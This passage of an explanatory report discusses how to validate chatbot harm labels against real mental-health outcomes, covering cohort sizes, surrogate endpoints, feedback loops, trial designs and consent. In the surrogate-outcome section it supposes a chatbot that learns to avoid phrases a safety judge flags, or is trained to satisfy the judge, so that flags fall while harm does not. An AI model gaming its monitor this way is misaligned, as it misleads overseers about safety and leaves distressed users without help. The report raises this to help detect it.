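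Researchers could run a better test on the data by checking whether the first week's labels alone predict dependence at the end of the month among people with the same dependence score after that week. The labels would then come before the changes they are supposed to predict, though this would still be a study of mild outcomes in mostly healthy people.

Another limitation is that the results leave out 61% of the recruits. To count as completing the study, participants had to fill in every weekly survey, never miss more than three daily surveys in a row, and have at least 10 conversations in the assigned format. The results would therefore exclude anyone who dropped out because they were bored or too distressed to continue.

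Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because people drop out afterward. Suppose 280 people start in each of two conditions and 110 finish in each. If 30 people leave the first condition because the chatbot made them feel worse, and 30 leave the second because they found it dull, the two groups of finishers may look the same. In the trial, an average of 109 people completed each condition and the smallest group had 99, so the dropout rates were probably similar, but the reasons for dropping out may have differed.

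### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) followed people for much longer. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, how much they confided in them, how satisfied they were with their lives, and how supported they felt.

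People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to use them heavily a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower well-being. The researchers concluded that continued use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavy users spent less time with other people in person.

This is only weak evidence that chatbot use predicts later well-being. Once the researchers accounted for use at the second survey, use at the first had almost no association with later well-being (a standardized coefficient of −0.03 for intensity, which could easily be chance). The indirect association, through continued use, was also −0.03, making the total −0.06. Knowing how intensively someone used chatbots at the first survey would therefore barely help to predict their well-being a year later.

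The indirect association also relies on measurements of chatbot use, time with other people and well-being that were all taken in the second survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they had become unhappy or lost friends. A third survey would help to show which change came first.

Dropout was 63%, about as high as in the trial, mainly because nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. People who had used chatbots intensively and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for such differences, but it can't fully correct for causes of dropout that nobody measured, such as a crisis between the surveys.

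The study had no transcripts, so it can't validate a conversation label. But it shows that a company shouldn't rely on a survey website to follow users for a year. A company can contact its own users directly, although some will have deleted their accounts.

### Chat logs and treatment records

The study closest to what is needed is a joint project of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University. UCSF announced in January 2026 that the project would compare psychiatric patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident who leads the work, hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict an acute crisis. Companies could use these markers to restrict access or, for children, to alert parents.

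The study has no published results yet. *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (UCSF Magazine, fall 2026) reports that the team was inviting patients at the university's psychiatry and behavioral health clinics to send in their logs.

The treatment records contain dates, so this study should be more informative than a single survey. Researchers could see whether alarming conversations began before a patient's first symptoms, during the episode or after treatment. The records also contain diagnoses that clinicians made independently of a judge's labels.

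A marker could still predict a crisis without causing it. Sarma mentions a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are an early sign of mania, but stopping them wouldn't prevent it. Long nights with a chatbot could be a similar sign. If so, a label might help clinicians notice an episode early even if the chatbot had done no harm.

Another of Sarma's examples shows why researchers should follow users and not just conversations. A colleague's patient, who worries about her health, describes an ache or pain to ChatGPT 20 times a day and gets the same sensible reassurance each time. A judge could correctly rate every reply as harmless, even though the repeated reassurance may be making her anxiety worse.

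Because the study includes only patients, it can't show how often a marker would raise false alarms among ordinary users. Measuring that rate requires a cohort study, in which researchers choose people by how their conversations were labelled and follow them whether or not they become ill.

### How many people to follow

Suppose a company wants to know whether users whose conversations are labelled severe are more likely to have a bad outcome, such as a psychiatric admission, within a year. It invites groups of flagged and unflagged users to take part. As in a case-control study, the company should match the two groups on chatbot version, dates and amount of use, and the people who assess the outcomes shouldn't know who was flagged.

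The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₀ × (1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₁ is the share of flagged users with a bad outcome, and p₀ is the same share among unflagged users. The number 7.85 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level.

If 2% of flagged users and 1% of unflagged users have a bad outcome, the study needs about 2,300 people in each group. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of Claude conversations, so finding 2,300 flagged users would require screening about 3 million conversations, even if no user were flagged twice.

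False alarms greatly increase the number of people the study needs. If only 40% of the flags are correct and users flagged by mistake have the same 1% risk as everyone else, the rate among all flagged users is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.4%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.4, and the study needs about 11,600 people per group.

| Bad outcomes, flagged and unflagged | People per group | Conversations to screen |
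|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 | 260,000 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 | 3 million |
| 1.4% and 1% (only 40% of flags correct) | about 11,600 | 15 million |
| 0.026% and 0.013% | about 181,000 | 240 million |

First episodes of psychosis would be a poor choice of outcome because they are too rare, as the last row shows. The rate in that row comes from the published version of the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which found "AI psychosis" in 28 of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, or 0.013%. Clinicians surely missed or didn't record some cases, but even ten times that rate would be far below 1%. A cohort study is more practical when the outcome is more common, such as a clear worsening of depression as measured by an interview.

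A large company could easily screen enough conversations, but it would be harder to recruit about 5,800 flagged users, keep in touch with them for a year and find out what happened to them. If one in ten users agreed to take part and 40% of those completed the study, about the same share as in the two studies above, the company would have to screen 76 million conversations for the 2% and 1% comparison. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would reach that number in less than a day.

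Following more unflagged users would help a little. With four for each flagged user, the study would need about 1,700 flagged users instead of 2,300, but it would have to follow 6,900 unflagged ones.

A flagged conversation may already have affected people by the time the company recruits them. If a chatbot made someone's depression worse on Monday, a questionnaire on Wednesday would record the worse state as the starting point. The company could instead recruit volunteers in advance, give them all a questionnaire and wait for some of their conversations to be flagged.

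The number of volunteers needed depends on how the flags are distributed across users. Suppose each volunteer has 20 conversations a week for half a year. If severe conversations are spread randomly across users, about a third of the volunteers will be flagged at least once, and about 7,100 volunteers will be enough. If all the severe conversations come from a few people who have no other kind, the company will need about 3 million volunteers. It could narrow this range before starting by counting how many different users its existing flags belong to.

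The company should also not rely only on questionnaires to measure outcomes. If flagged users who become ill stop answering while unflagged users keep answering, the label will look less predictive than it is. Hospital and death records don't depend on whether someone feels well enough to reply, although they miss people who never seek care.

### When fewer flags don't mean less harm

Because real outcomes are rare and slow to appear, companies will be tempted to use the label as a surrogate outcome in place of harm. For example, a company might release a new version of its chatbot to half of its users, see the rate of severe labels fall by half, and announce that the new version is safer.

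The statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for using a surrogate in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* quotes the definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be "a valid test" of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice wrote the conditions for outcomes that occur over time. For a label and a harm that are each either present or absent, they are roughly these:

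- **The label predicts harm:** P(harm | label) differs from P(harm).
- **The label captures the whole effect of the change:** P(harm | label, version) = P(harm | label), so that among users with the same label, the risk is the same whichever version they used.
- **The effect on the label carries through to harm:** if the new version changes how many users get the label, it must also change the average risk of harm.

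A cohort study tests only the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, and a label can fail it even if it is an excellent predictor. Suppose that 100,000 people use each version, and that the new version gives no better advice than the old one but has learned to avoid phrases that affect the judge's labels.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 1,000 | 500 |
| Flagged users harmed | 20 (2%) | 10 (2%) |
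| Unflagged users harmed | 99 (0.10%) | 109 (0.11%) |
| All users harmed | 119 | 119 |

With either version, flagged users are about 20 times as likely to come to harm as unflagged ones. But halving the number of flags has prevented no harm. It has only moved ten of the harmed users into the unflagged group. The only sign of this failure is a rise in the risk among unflagged users from 0.10% to 0.11%. A company could easily miss that difference, because detecting it would take about 1.8 million people per version.

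The ChatGPT trial contains a real case of labels and an outcome moving in opposite directions. People assigned to personal topics triggered the emotional classifiers more often than people who could discuss anything. But after adjustment for time spent, they ended the month slightly less dependent on the chatbot. A company that used those labels as a surrogate for dependence would have wrongly concluded that the personal topics increased it. (The personal topics did go with slightly more loneliness, so they weren't clearly better for people.)

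Even meeting Prentice's conditions doesn't prove that the surrogate helps cause the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the conditions don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Mania, for example, could cause both alarming conversations and a hospital admission. Ignoring such causes can lead to the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse. The chatbot in the earlier example, which changes the subject when a user sounds hopeless, might have this effect, because flags would fall but fewer users would get help.

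*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. A company could learn more by measuring both flags and outcomes in a series of randomized product changes. If the changes that reduced flags the most also reduced distress or hospital admissions the most, the label would be a reasonable surrogate for those outcomes when testing similar changes. It might still fail for a very different change, such as a new model trained to satisfy the judge.

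### When a good classifier looks wrong

A follow-up study can also mislead if the company helps the people it flags. Each harm that the help prevents then looks like a false alarm, as in the earlier hotline example. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models that prompt the most effective treatments may therefore appear the least accurate.

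Acting on a model's predictions can also make the model look more accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule that denies patients a life-support treatment if a model gives them less than a 10% chance of survival. More of them die without the treatment, which seems to confirm the model's predictions. Similarly, a company that locked the accounts of flagged users might cut some of them off from the only place they talked about their problems. If they got worse, the classifier would look more accurate.

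Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the first kind of error for medical prediction models in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When warnings raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% and its apparent positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model hadn't changed.

They also derive a correction. If treatment prevents harm only through the warnings, then:

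true positive predictive value = observed value + (harm prevented, as a share of all users) ÷ (share of users flagged)

In the table above, 20 of the 1,000 users flagged with the old version came to harm. Suppose the company had offered the flagged users help that prevented 12 of those cases. The observed positive predictive value would then be 0.8%. The 12 prevented cases are 0.012% of the 100,000 users. Dividing that by the 1% of users who were flagged gives a correction of 1.2 percentage points, which brings the value back to the true 2%.

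But the company needs to know that the help prevented 12 cases, which it can't learn by watching flagged users alone. It has to estimate the effect of the help from a trial, or from other data by assuming that it has measured everything that affects both who gets help and who comes to harm. Ansari and colleagues also limit their method to models that make a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, but chatbot users may be flagged many times, and each response may affect the next conversation.

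The same problem makes validation studies go out of date. Researchers may have measured a classifier's accuracy before anyone acted on its flags, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes that putting a model into use can invalidate its predictions. A company therefore needs a way to keep checking the classifier while helping people.

### Testing a classifier while helping people

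One option is silent scoring, in which the company runs a new classifier for a while without acting on its flags, so the flags can't change the outcomes. Because existing safeguards would continue, the company would be measuring how well the classifier predicts harm among users who already get the usual help.

Silent scoring is hard to justify if the classifier might identify someone in immediate danger. With users' consent, the company could instead score old conversations whose outcomes have already occurred, so that it would not be withholding help from anyone who could still benefit. However, these conversations would be with an older chatbot, and the company may have deleted many of them.

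A second option is to give all flagged users the usual support and randomly choose half to receive something extra, such as an offer to talk to a counselor. This would show whether acting on the label helps, which silent scoring can't show. The half without the extra offer would also show how often flagged users come to harm with the usual support.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 2% of flagged users have a bad outcome and the extra support reduces this to 1.5%, the company would need about 10,800 people in each group. A stronger design would also offer the support to some randomly chosen unflagged users. If the support helped them just as much, the company might do better to offer it to everyone than to improve its classifier.

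Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or teams to use a prediction model or not, but they warn that these trials are expensive and can take years. By then the model may be outdated. An AI company can randomize individual users much more quickly, but it still has to wait for the outcomes, and its chatbot may change every few months.

The third option is to compare users just above and just below the cutoff for acting on a score. Suppose a judge gives each conversation a score from 0 to 100, and the company offers a counselor at 70 or above. Users whose conversations score 69 and 70 should be very similar, apart from the offer. If 1.2% of users just below the cutoff have a bad outcome and 0.8% of those just above it do, the offer probably helped. Random variation in the judge's scores makes this comparison more convincing, because chance then partly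 decides which borderline users get the offer.

This design doesn't require withholding help for research, because the company would have used a cutoff anyway. But detecting the difference between 1.2% and 0.8% would take about 9,700 people on each side of the cutoff, all close to it. The result would apply only to borderline users, and the help may work differently for people with a score of 95. The method also needs a finer scale than Anthropic's four levels, because a conversation rated "moderate" may be very different from one rated "severe".

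Silent scoring is therefore best for measuring how well a label predicts harm, and randomizing support is best for deciding whether to act on the label. The cutoff comparison is a reasonable substitute when a company can't run a randomized trial.

### Acute risk and consent

None of these designs should delay help for someone who appears to be in immediate danger of suicide. If a user describes a plan for that night, the company should respond at once, whichever group the user is in. Researchers could still compare two kinds of help if both seemed adequate and nobody knew which was better. They should also have staff ready to respond when a follow-up questionnaire reveals a crisis, and decide in advance when to stop the study.

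Follow-up studies are limited in what they can show about the most serious cases, because everyone at acute risk should get help, and nobody can then observe what would have happened without it. For some questions, researchers can use simulations instead. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) based simulated crises on chat logs donated by 22 people, because collecting real crisis conversations over months would put vulnerable people at risk. Researchers can use simulated users to test how a chatbot responds, but not whether a label predicts harm.

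Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional well-being. For their survey of ordinary ChatGPT users, OpenAI used an internal user number to link the answers to classifier labels, without people reading the conversations. Trial participants explicitly consented to analysis of their individual data. Sehgal and colleagues also had the consent of the people who donated their ChatGPT histories.

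Hospitals can sometimes study existing records without asking each patient for consent. An ethics board waived consent for the Vanderbilt study, and South London and Maudsley, a mental health service, plans to search anonymized records for mentions of chatbots. Neither approach would allow a company's labels to be linked to hospital records, because someone would have to know which account belongs to which patient.

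The consent form for that link should state which records the researchers will use, for how long, and whether they will see the conversations or only the labels. It should also explain how to withdraw and include the company's promise not to use the medical information to train models, target advertising or restrict accounts. It is best to ask people when they are well, since someone may not be able to decide freely during a crisis or a delusion.

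The company and the hospital don't need to see each other's data. The company could send an independent research group each volunteer's labels under a code number, and the hospital could send the outcomes under the same code. The researchers would have neither names nor transcripts. Without transcripts they couldn't find out why a label was wrong, so they could ask volunteers for separate permission to read particular conversations. Reading them would matter most for flagged users who stayed well and unflagged users who came to harm.

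People who agree to all this will differ from those who refuse. If its privacy terms allow it to compile totals for each group, a company can measure part of the difference without medical records by comparing how often the judge flags each group's conversations. If the judge flags 0.03% of volunteers' conversations and 0.08% of everyone else's, the study has probably missed many of the people who were most important to follow.
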